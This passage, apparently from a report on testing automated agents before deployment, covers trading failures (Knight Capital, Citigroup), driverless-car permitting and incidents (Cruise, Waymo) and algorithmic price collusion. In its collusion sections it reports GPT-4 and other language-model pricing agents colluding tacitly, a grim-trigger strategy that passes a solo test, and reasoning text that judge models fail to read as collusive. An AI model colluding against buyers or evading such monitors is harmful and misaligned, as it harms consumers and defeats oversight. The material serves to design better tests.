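From 27 July 2012 Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and the firm had no written procedure requiring a check. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that it had filled them.

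In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold by mistake. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made up more than half of the trading. Because of Knight's trades, some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

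A thorough test of the new code would probably have found nothing wrong, since the code worked on every server that had it. The staged rollout didn't help either, because it was meant to limit the damage from bad new code, and the danger came from the server that didn't have the new code. To catch the problem, Knight would have had to test all its servers together as they stood on the morning of 1 August, including the old code.

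Knight also missed chances to catch the error later. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to any control that could stop the orders.

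Under a rule adopted in 2010, American brokers with market access had to review their controls regularly, and their chief executives had to certify each year that the controls complied. The SEC found Knight's 2012 certification defective. In announcing a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) said Knight had largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, when it should have asked what might happen if the router malfunctioned. A firm that certifies itself can easily make this mistake, because checking existing controls is simpler than looking for missing ones.

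RTS 6, which came later, addresses some of these weaknesses. It requires a designated person to review any material change to a firm's live trading systems, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. A reviewer who compared the eight servers would have caught the mistake. But the regulation ties the depth of the review to the size of the change, and copying code to a server can look like a small change.

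### An order for $444 billion

The Nordic flash crash of 2 May 2022 began when a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage, who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, a pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden, then clicked "OK" on a second box that showed a total of about $196 billion.

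An algorithm that splits large orders into small pieces and sells them over the day received part of a wildly mistaken order and processed it as usual. Citigroup's automatic controls stopped most of the order at several points.

| Stage | Stopped, $ billion | Remaining, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the order | 0 | 444 |
| Fixed limits in the order system | 248 | 196 |
| First checks in the trading system | 7 | 189 |
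| Suspensions while the algorithm was selling | 163 | 26 |

The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest of the order at 09:10, about a quarter of an hour after placing it. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was over 0.3% of the mistaken total but 24 times what the trader had intended. Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) reports that share indices fell by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden. Its disciplinary committee concluded that the order was the main cause of the crash. Prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and British regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

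The team that normally watched these trades was on leave for a public holiday in Britain. While the algorithm was still selling, staff at the firm were checking the newswires to find out why prices were falling. The colleagues covering for the absent team did not pass on 284 alerts. Another team emailed them 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority criticises how Citigroup tested its algorithms. The firm tested each system separately and did not test how an order flowed through several of them to the market. Such a test might have revealed that the London order system had no fixed limit on the total value of a basket of shares, although the same desk in New York had had one since 2013. There was a limit on each individual stock, but at $2 billion it was too high to be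 of much use, and the firm later cut it to $250 million.

An earlier accident at the same firm shows how steps that are sensible on their own can combine badly. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, which should have left the market almost undisturbed. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first half. It went through without a matching sale and pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange's limit worked correctly, and splitting an oversized order is normally the right response, so the mistake is visible only when the two orders are considered together.

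After the 2022 crash, ESMA coordinated a review of the controls that firms apply before sending an order to the market. Most firms had them, but their quality varied. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA therefore insists on "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override alone or avoid by splitting the order. These controls apply to every order, whether a person or an algorithm created it, so they can catch mistakes that no test of the algorithm would reveal, such as an error in the original instruction.

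### Many algorithms at once

None of these tests measures how a group of algorithms behaves together. European firms must test whether an algorithm contributes to disorderly trading, which depends on the whole market. But each firm can test only its own algorithms, and can't know how its rivals' algorithms will respond. If it tests against recorded prices, those prices won't react to anything the algorithm does.

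An invented example shows how far a solo test can understate an algorithm's effect. Suppose ten algorithms each sell once, and each sale lowers the price by 0.3% of its starting level. The first sells when the price has fallen by 2%, the second at 2.3%, the third at 2.6%, and so on. If bad news lowers the price by 2%, the first algorithm sells, which triggers the second, until all ten have sold and the price is down by 5%. In a solo test, the first algorithm adds only 0.3 percentage points to the fall. With the other nine present, it adds 3 points, ten times as much, because without it the price would have stopped at 2% and none of the others would have sold.

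Exchanges do look at their members together in some ways. Under RTS 7, an exchange must monitor the combined flow of orders, be able to raise an alert within five seconds, and simulate its members' activity when it stress-tests its own systems. The simulation is meant to show when the exchange's hardware and software would fail, so an exchange could pass by processing every order in a market crash without delay. The rules also do not require a test for tacit collusion, in which prices stay above the competitive level without agreement between sellers.

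India's exchanges are better placed to run a joint test because they already have to run simulations on the algorithms. They could put many registered algorithms into one simulated market, then add a new one and record what changes. SEBI doesn't ask for this. It would also be hard to do while keeping strategies secret, which investors want and SEBI tells exchanges to do, and it would leave out unregistered algorithms that send fewer than ten orders a second.

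Central banks have begun to treat this as a problem for the whole financial system. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and respond alike under stress, amplifying a shock. This can happen even if no individual algorithm is faulty. Each firm that sells to limit its losses is being prudent, but the price it gets depends on how many others are selling.

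British members of parliament wanted the Bank to go further and recommended stress tests specifically for AI. In her reply of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that it was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when AI trading agents might herd, meaning all buy or sell at once. The work could also explore whether giving agents goals that take account of public policy would make herding less likely. At the time, the Bank had no evidence that firms were using generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the financial system, but it expected the risks to grow, possibly fast.

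Breeden's tone was more urgent by the summer. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, she said central banks had to make sure the next technological surprise did not become a test of financial stability. Seers reported for Reuters that she thought agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones. Trading firms were still using autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks, but she said this could change quickly. Earlier that month the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had called for tighter safeguards around AI agents.

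FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Citigroup's crash supports her second point, since a person twice approved the order on a screen that showed it was far too large.

The simulations that the Bank describes are research into how types of agents behave, and they would not decide whether a firm may deploy a particular algorithm. To use one as an admission test, an exchange would need realistic stand-ins for the other members' algorithms. It would also have to measure how adding the candidate changes trading under different kinds of stress, because an algorithm that calms trading on an ordinary day may set off the others in a crash. If several firms built their agents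 on the same language model, the test population would need to reflect that similarity, because a population of varied, independent traders would make the candidate look safer than it was.

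## Permits for driverless cars

Unlike a trading firm, which can practise with dummy securities, a new driver eventually has to practise in real traffic. Many governments therefore license young drivers in steps, a system called graduated driver licensing. Learners may drive only with an experienced adult beside them. Later they may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several teenage passengers. The passenger limit exists because a teenager who drives well alone may drive worse with friends in the car. Drivers who avoid serious offences for a set period get a full licence.

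*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) reviewed 34 studies of these schemes. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, probably in part because they drove less.

The benefit of graduated licensing may not last. In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), Masten, Foss and Marshall compared American states over time. Under the strictest schemes, the rate of fatal crashes was 26% lower among 16-year-old drivers but 12% higher among 18-year-olds, with no clear difference for teenagers as a whole. One possible reason is that some teenagers wait to drive until 18, when the restrictions often no longer apply, and then start with little practice. Another is that driving under restrictions doesn't prepare people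 for the situations the restrictions rule out.

Cars in a driverless fleet run the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them, whereas learner drivers mostly make their own mistakes. A regulator that approves the software is in effect licensing the whole fleet at once.

### California's four permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which covers commercial and public use. A company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry paying passengers. The DMV adopted new rules for its permits on 28 April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

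| Permit | Who decides | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | The company's own trials in controlled conditions, and a description of its safety case |
| Testing without a safety driver | DMV | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and records of collisions, system failures and hard braking |
| Deployment without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles without a safety driver, and records that also cover cars that got stuck |
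| Carrying paying passengers | CPUC | A DMV permit, and an application on which the commissioners vote |

At each step the company names the conditions in which its cars can drive, such as the area, road types and weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Before a car goes on a public road, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires the company to test it in controlled conditions that resemble that domain as closely as practicable. The company itself then decides whether the car is safe enough to start. It also needs to show that it could pay $5 million in damages.

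A company with many cars can meet the mileage requirement quickly. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) objected that 100 cars driving 25 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 20 days. Heavy lorries, which the new rules allow for the first time, need ten times as many miles at each step.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The company has to describe how its evidence supports the argument, but it doesn't have to hand over all the evidence, which the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts. The requirement resembles the European rule that a trading firm must explain to an exchange how it tested its algorithm, although the DMV has more power to follow up than an exchange does.

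California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV must then approve a complete application if the submitted information satisfies it that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The standard contains no maximum crash rate, so the DMV has to judge what is unreasonable.

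Companies used to report every time a test car left automated mode, even when the safety driver took over only as a precaution. The DMV concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Under the new rules, companies report only takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. This gives safety drivers one less reason to hesitate before taking over, but companies have to judge which takeovers they must report.

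A company needs separate permission to carry passengers, which it applies for from the CPUC after getting its DMV permit, according to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling on passenger services. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) reports that the CPUC has adopted broad goals such as protecting passengers but declined to set performance targets. The two agencies can take different amounts of time to decide. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the CPUC approved a large expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on 14 August 2026. The DMV had approved the same areas in 2025.

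### Permission to add cars

A company with a deployment permit needs new approval before it adds areas, road types, hours or a new vehicle model to its service, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. It normally has to drive another 25,000 test miles first. The list of changes doesn't include adding more cars of the same model or updating their driving software. California therefore defines a material change mostly by where and when a car drives, much as Wikipedia defines one by a bot's task.

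In SFCTA's *Final Comments at DMV AV Hearing* (2023), San Francisco officials asked whether permits capped the number of vehicles and recommended that fleets grow gradually. A few months later SFMTA (2023), the city's transport agency, warned that the CPUC's draft approval for Waymo would allow a fleet of unlimited size. The 2026 rules require a company that tests cars without drivers to tell local authorities how many it will use, but the equivalent notice for deployment still doesn't require a number.

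Nevada does limit fleet sizes. The Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) reports permits for Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, that allow Tesla up to 5,000 driverless cars in the first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. These limits are high for a first stage, but they at least give the regulator a chance to examine the effects before the fleets grow further.

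California has given the DMV and police new powers to monitor driverless cars after admission. Under the state's new rules, the DMV can reduce a fleet, restrict its hours or require a person in each car once a problem has appeared. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

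### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised driverless vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver's safety, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. If W is road safety, this aim is very close to the marginal effect. But it applies to the principles and to automated vehicles as a whole, and the Act doesn't require a separate estimate for each applicant. A fleet could also meet the aim of careful driving but miss this one, if it drew passengers off trains and added enough traffic to make the roads more dangerous.

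Local bodies have more say than in California. The government needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority before it permits a driverless service that resembles a taxi. It must also consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. San Francisco's officials could only comment on the state's decisions. Cruise (2021), a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, argued to the CPUC that many of the officials' concerns were outside the commission's jurisdiction.

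The Act leaves much of the detail to secondary rules, including how a tester would establish that software drives like a careful and competent person. In June 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots without safety drivers could begin in spring 2026. It planned to bring the full system, including the main test, into force in the second half of 2027.

### What Cruise left out

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC authorised Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days one Cruise car got stuck in wet concrete and two others crashed, one with a fire engine. Eight days after the approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, according to Axios' *Robotaxis face challenges amid expansion in San Francisco* (2023).

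On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. According to Cruise's later recall report to the federal road safety regulator, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, but the software applied that rule to the wrong situation.

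On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. According to its order, Cruise met officials the day after the collision and showed them video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again, and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended the permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

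Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show all of it, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had chosen to rely on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. By the firm's account, Cruise had not set out to deceive the DMV, but officials still left the meeting without learning about the dragging, the most important fact about the collision.

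In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the road safety regulator a false report about the collision, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following month.

Staged deployment depends on an accurate record of the previous stage, and in this case the company kept that record. The DMV found the gap in it only because a second agency had obtained better information. The 2026 rules let the DMV suspend a permit, after 30 days' notice, if a company includes misleading information in any submission or fails to answer a request. It can still suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety. These penalties make concealment riskier, but the DMV still gets most of its data from the companies.

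### When a fleet stops at once

A driverless car that stops when its software has low confidence usually does well when tested alone, because a stationary car rarely hurts anybody. In a city, the stopped car may block an ambulance, and if the same problem lowers confidence in many cars, they all stop at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) includes accounts of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to SFCTA's summary of a hearing the following March, officials said over 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages, which could include the same car more than once.

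People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the emergency services moved at least two of them. At least three cars directly hindered emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo had told the CPUC in January that its stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The hearing's count is consistent with that.

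Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the problem to a backlog of requests to remote assistants. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everybody stops and takes turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and too many cars asked at once. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

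The same precaution can work for a small fleet and fail for a large one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 assistants each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for five minutes before it needs to ask again. A fleet of 100 cars makes about 18 requests a minute, and hardly any car waits. A fleet of 1,000 makes far more requests than the assistants can answer. Only 40 cars can set off each minute, so 200 are moving at any time and the other 800 are standing in the road, where each waits 20 minutes for an answer.

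If the company adds another 100 cars, 200 will still be moving, but the number standing will rise to 900. On an ordinary day, when each car might drive for an hour between requests, the same 20 assistants could easily look after all 1,100. A good record over millions of ordinary miles would therefore not reveal the problem.

According to an account from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, the stalled robotaxis also blocked one another, so somebody would have to free certain cars before others could move. Remote assistants may struggle to do this if their system treats each car as a separate problem.

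Waymo chose to send its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews. Cutting the number of requests addresses the cause of the backlog, but it means fewer human checks at junctions where the lights have failed. Information about power cuts may also do little to help in other events that confuse many cars at once, such as an earthquake that blocks streets. At the March hearing Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had for each car, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

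Some of the 2026 rules are relevant to this kind of failure. Emergency officials must be able to reach a company's remote staff within 30 seconds. They can also declare an area closed to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Closing an area would help if the cars can still move, but less if they are already queued for assistance.

The rules are weaker on the queue for assistants. A company has to describe how it decides how many assistants should be available, but the California DMV doesn't set a minimum number or require a trial in which much of the fleet asks for help at once. The new reports of stuck cars would also miss many stoppages, because a car counts as "immobilised" only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then continues once an assistant answers doesn't count.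 Under that definition, the reports for 20 December might have listed the 63 retrievals and left out most of the 1,500 stalled cars.

The framework that SFCTA proposed three months before the power cut would come closer to testing collective outcomes. It has five stages, with limits on fleet size that loosen as a company meets standards for collisions, unplanned stops, retrievals and obstruction of emergency crews. A company that did badly could go back a stage. SFCTA had to try the framework out on made-up data because companies don't report enough real data, and its pass marks are only placeholders. Gradual growth would not have guaranteed a warning, since a fleet can pass through every stage without meeting a large power cut, so it would be useful to add a simulated one.

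### One car's effect on the traffic behind it

A driverless car can also improve traffic for everyone around it. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and further back cars stop for no visible reason. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, measured how a single autonomous car affects this pattern. They put more than 20 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around. At first people drove all the cars, and waves of braking soon appeared although nothing blocked the road.

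The researchers then let a computer control the speed of one car. The car stayed close to the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap ahead grow and shrink, and braked very little. The drivers behind it had less reason to brake, and the wave faded. In one run, hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre. Fuel use across all the cars fell by 42.5%, and the number of cars passing a given point each hour rose by 14%. In another run, a trained person drove the car in a similar way and also calmed the traffic, so this style of driving can work without a computer.

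This study comes close to measuring a marginal effect directly. The car was on the ring throughout, so the study compared two ways of driving it. That is more relevant to a driverless car that replaces a human-driven one than a comparison of the ring with and without the car. A solo test would have missed the benefit, because a car alone on the ring has no wave to calm. A tester might even have marked the car down for leaving a large gap.

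On ordinary roads, though, drivers can change lanes and fill the gap. In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, ran a larger trial on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They sent 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour, with people at the wheel, while roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. Estimates from an energy model suggest that vehicles closer behind the controlled cars used less fuel. This evidence is weaker than the ring's because traffic differs from one morning to the next.

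California's deployment application covers the mileage, collisions, hard braking and immobilisations of the company's own cars, but not delays or braking among the vehicles around them. If a driverless car brakes sharply and two other drivers collide a quarter of a mile behind it, the company may never know about the collision.

The DMV's legal task is to ensure that the cars operate safely, which partly explains the omission. Measuring traffic also requires cameras along miles of road, and the results depend on how busy the road is and how many of its cars belong to the fleet. But a company can change how its cars drive with a software update, so a regulator could ask it to alternate between two driving styles each week on the same roads, during an early stage of deployment, and compare the traffic around its cars.

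## Pricing algorithms that collude only in company

A single pricing algorithm can rarely raise the prices in a market, because its customers would buy from a rival. Its rivals must also keep their prices high, as they do in tacit collusion. Two petrol stations on the same road can collude this way, without any agreement, by watching each other's signs.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as sellers rewarding a rival for keeping its price high and punishing the rival for cutting it. High prices alone don't meet this definition, since they can have other causes, such as a legal minimum price.

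Harrington also explains why competition law seldom applies to tacit collusion. American and European law forbids agreements to limit competition, and courts usually want evidence that the firms communicated. If two programs only observe each other's prices, there is no communication to find. A regulator that waits for harm may therefore have no offence to prosecute, which strengthens the case for testing pricing agents before they enter a market.

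### A strategy that passes the wrong test

In this invented example, two sellers each choose a high or low price every week. The table gives one seller's weekly profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Seller charges low | 14 | 6 |

In any single week, a seller earns 4 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival charges. Sellers that care only about the current week will both charge the low price and earn 6 each.

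Suppose an operator submits an agent that charges the high price until its rival charges the low one, and then charges the low price for good. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. The gatekeeper tests the agent for 100 weeks against a rival that always charges the low price. The agent charges the high price in the first week and the low price for the other 99, so its record looks competitive. But if two competing sellers both deploy this agent, both copies will charge buyers the high price indefinitely.

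Each seller has a reason to stick to the rule if it cares enough about the future. Let d be the weight it puts on next week's profit, so that a profit of 1 next week is worth d today, and a profit of 1 the week after is worth d². Keeping the price high is worth

10 + 10d + 10d² + … = 10/(1 − d)

Undercutting earns 14 once and then 6 a week, because the rival switches to the low price:

14 + 6d + 6d² + … = 14 + 6d/(1 − d)

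Multiplying both by 1 − d shows that keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting when 10 ≥ 14 − 8d, which means d ≥ ½. Undercutting gains 4 this week and loses 4 in every later week, and when d = ½ those later losses are worth exactly 4 today. Few businesses value next week's profit at only half of this week's, so the condition is easy to meet.

A test partner that always charges the high price would expose this agent, because the agent would keep earning 10 a week when it could safely earn 14 by undercutting it. But a subtler agent could undercut rivals that never react and hold the high price only with rivals that do. To catch that agent, the test has to include partners that respond to its prices, and copies of the agent are the obvious ones to try first.

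### Algorithms that learn to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms could learn collusive strategies without being instructed to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate with each other.

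The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then prices gradually recovered. Collusion decreased with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

The punishments matter because high prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier simulation in which short-sighted algorithms with no memory, and therefore no way to punish anyone, held back output even more than far-sighted ones did. Hadfield and Koh cite research attributing high prices to too little experimentation, in which prices fell when the algorithms were forced to experiment more. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond to a related criticism by maintaining that algorithms that experiment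 at random do learn genuine collusion. Buyers pay too much in either case. For a gatekeeper, the cause matters mainly because it affects the remedy and how long the problem would last, since a firm would probably soon drop an algorithm that had learned badly.

A stronger objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning. At one price change an hour, 200,000 repetitions would take almost 23 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but real rivals might behave differently from simulated ones. Language models largely remove this objection because they can set sensible prices from the start.

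### Language models in the same market

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into almost the same simulated market. They first gave five models a solo test, in which each set prices for a monopolist. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs and the other models never did, so the researchers used GPT-4 in the main experiment, where it colluded. A sensible firm would also use a solo test like this to choose its pricing agent.

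Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 rounds. Each could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the rival being a program.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One included a warning not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor typically sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions, but they rose much higher with the warning, sometimes above the monopoly level. Neither version looks like an instruction to collude, so a gatekeeper who read only the instructions would probably approve both.

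Some of the agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised its price by about 0.04 on average, with a unit cost of 1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, so asking the model about its intentions would not have revealed the problem.

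In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a small open model from DeepSeek and with GPT-5.4. They started the DeepSeek agents near the competitive price to see whether they would stay there, and ran the market 20 times. In the table, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Each agent competed against another with the same model and instructions.

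| Model | Instructions | Average price | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Maximise profit; lower prices sell more | 1.69 | Fish and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Maximise profit; don't undermine profitability | 1.79 | Fish and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | Maximise profit | 1.67 | Riemer and colleagues |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | Maximise profit; avoid collusion | 1.90 | Riemer and colleagues |
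| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | 1.55 | Riemer and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit; avoid collusion | 1.47 | Riemer and colleagues |

Telling the DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion raised their average price but reduced their profits, because they often set prices too high to maximise profit. The results also varied widely between runs. This looks more like confusion than skilful collusion. Buyers would still have been worse off, but a test that measured only the sellers' profits would have counted the drop in profits as an improvement.

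GPT-5.4 followed the same one-sentence instruction almost perfectly and lowered its price to the competitive level. That result weakens Riemer and colleagues' own conclusion that reasoning models are predisposed to collude and that regulators should assume they will. But the operator can delete the instruction after the test, so a gatekeeper would have to approve the model and its instructions together.

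In the two-seller example, collusion depends on how much the sellers care about future profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models. Agents told to be patient raised prices, short-sighted ones priced competitively, and prices varied steadily with the weight on future profit. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. The results may differ because a model can apply a numerical weight more easily than a general preference, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

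Most of these experiments paired an agent with its own copy, which may exaggerate the risk of collusion. When Fish and colleagues gave the two GPT-4 agents different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent warned about profitability charged less than it had when paired with its copy. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing a language model with a Q-learning program pushed both towards competitive prices. Three language-model agents in the same paper could still collude, but took longer to coordinate.

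These results are a good reason to vary the test population, but copies of the same agent are still worth including, because sellers who buy the same pricing product or copy the same published instructions would bring near-identical agents to the market.

A test that measures only the price of one product can also miss collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues let language models decide how much of several products to make. The agents divided the market between them, so each faced less competition in the products it concentrated on.

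### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had adopted it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

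Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its local market was already changing. The researchers therefore used decisions by the brands' headquarters to estimate the software's effect. A headquarters' decision makes its stations more likely to adopt, but is less likely than a station's own decision to be a response to conditions at that station.

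In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimate that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, average margins didn't change when one station adopted it, but rose by 28% when both did. A margin is the gap between price and cost, so a 28% rise in a margin of 8 cents a litre would add a little over 2 cents to the price.

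The pattern fits collusion better than improved demand prediction, which should have helped stations without competitors too. The pattern also shows how an admission test could fail, because a trial at the first station in town to adopt the software would have found no effect on margins. Tacit collusion is still an inference, because the researchers could not inspect the programs and identified adopters from the same kind of price data that they were trying to explain.

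### Reading the program or running it

Harrington wanted to make collusion by autonomous programs unlawful even without an agreement, which would require a way to recognise a collusive program. According to Riemer and colleagues' summary, an investigator could either interpret how the program sets prices or simulate its behaviour. Interpretation would be enough for the grim-trigger agent, because its whole strategy fits in one sentence.

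A language model has no such rule to inspect, but it often writes out its reasoning before it sets a price. Riemer and colleagues tested whether that text would reveal collusion. They altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity as it reasoned, pushing it towards either competition or collusion. The average price ranged from 1.49 to 1.77, but a second model, which judged the written reasoning, put the probability of collusion between 32% and 34% throughout. A panel of seven models also failed to track the change. Reading the text can still help catch obvious cases, as the judge's estimate rose to 42% when the instructions openly told the agents to collude.

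Riemer and colleagues therefore favour simulation and would require a certificate before a reasoning agent may make market decisions. The tester would try each agent with copies of itself and with partners known to collude or compete, in scenarios kept off the public internet. To pass, the agent would have to price near the competitive level. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions, and any change to the agent, including further training, would void it. This definition of a material change is stricter than those for bots, trading algorithms and driverless cars, and the experiments with wording suggest that it needs to be.

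The proposal is an outline and doesn't include a finished test. A certificate for one product and region would be more reliable than one for a model in general, but sellers would need many certificates.

### An audit based on regret

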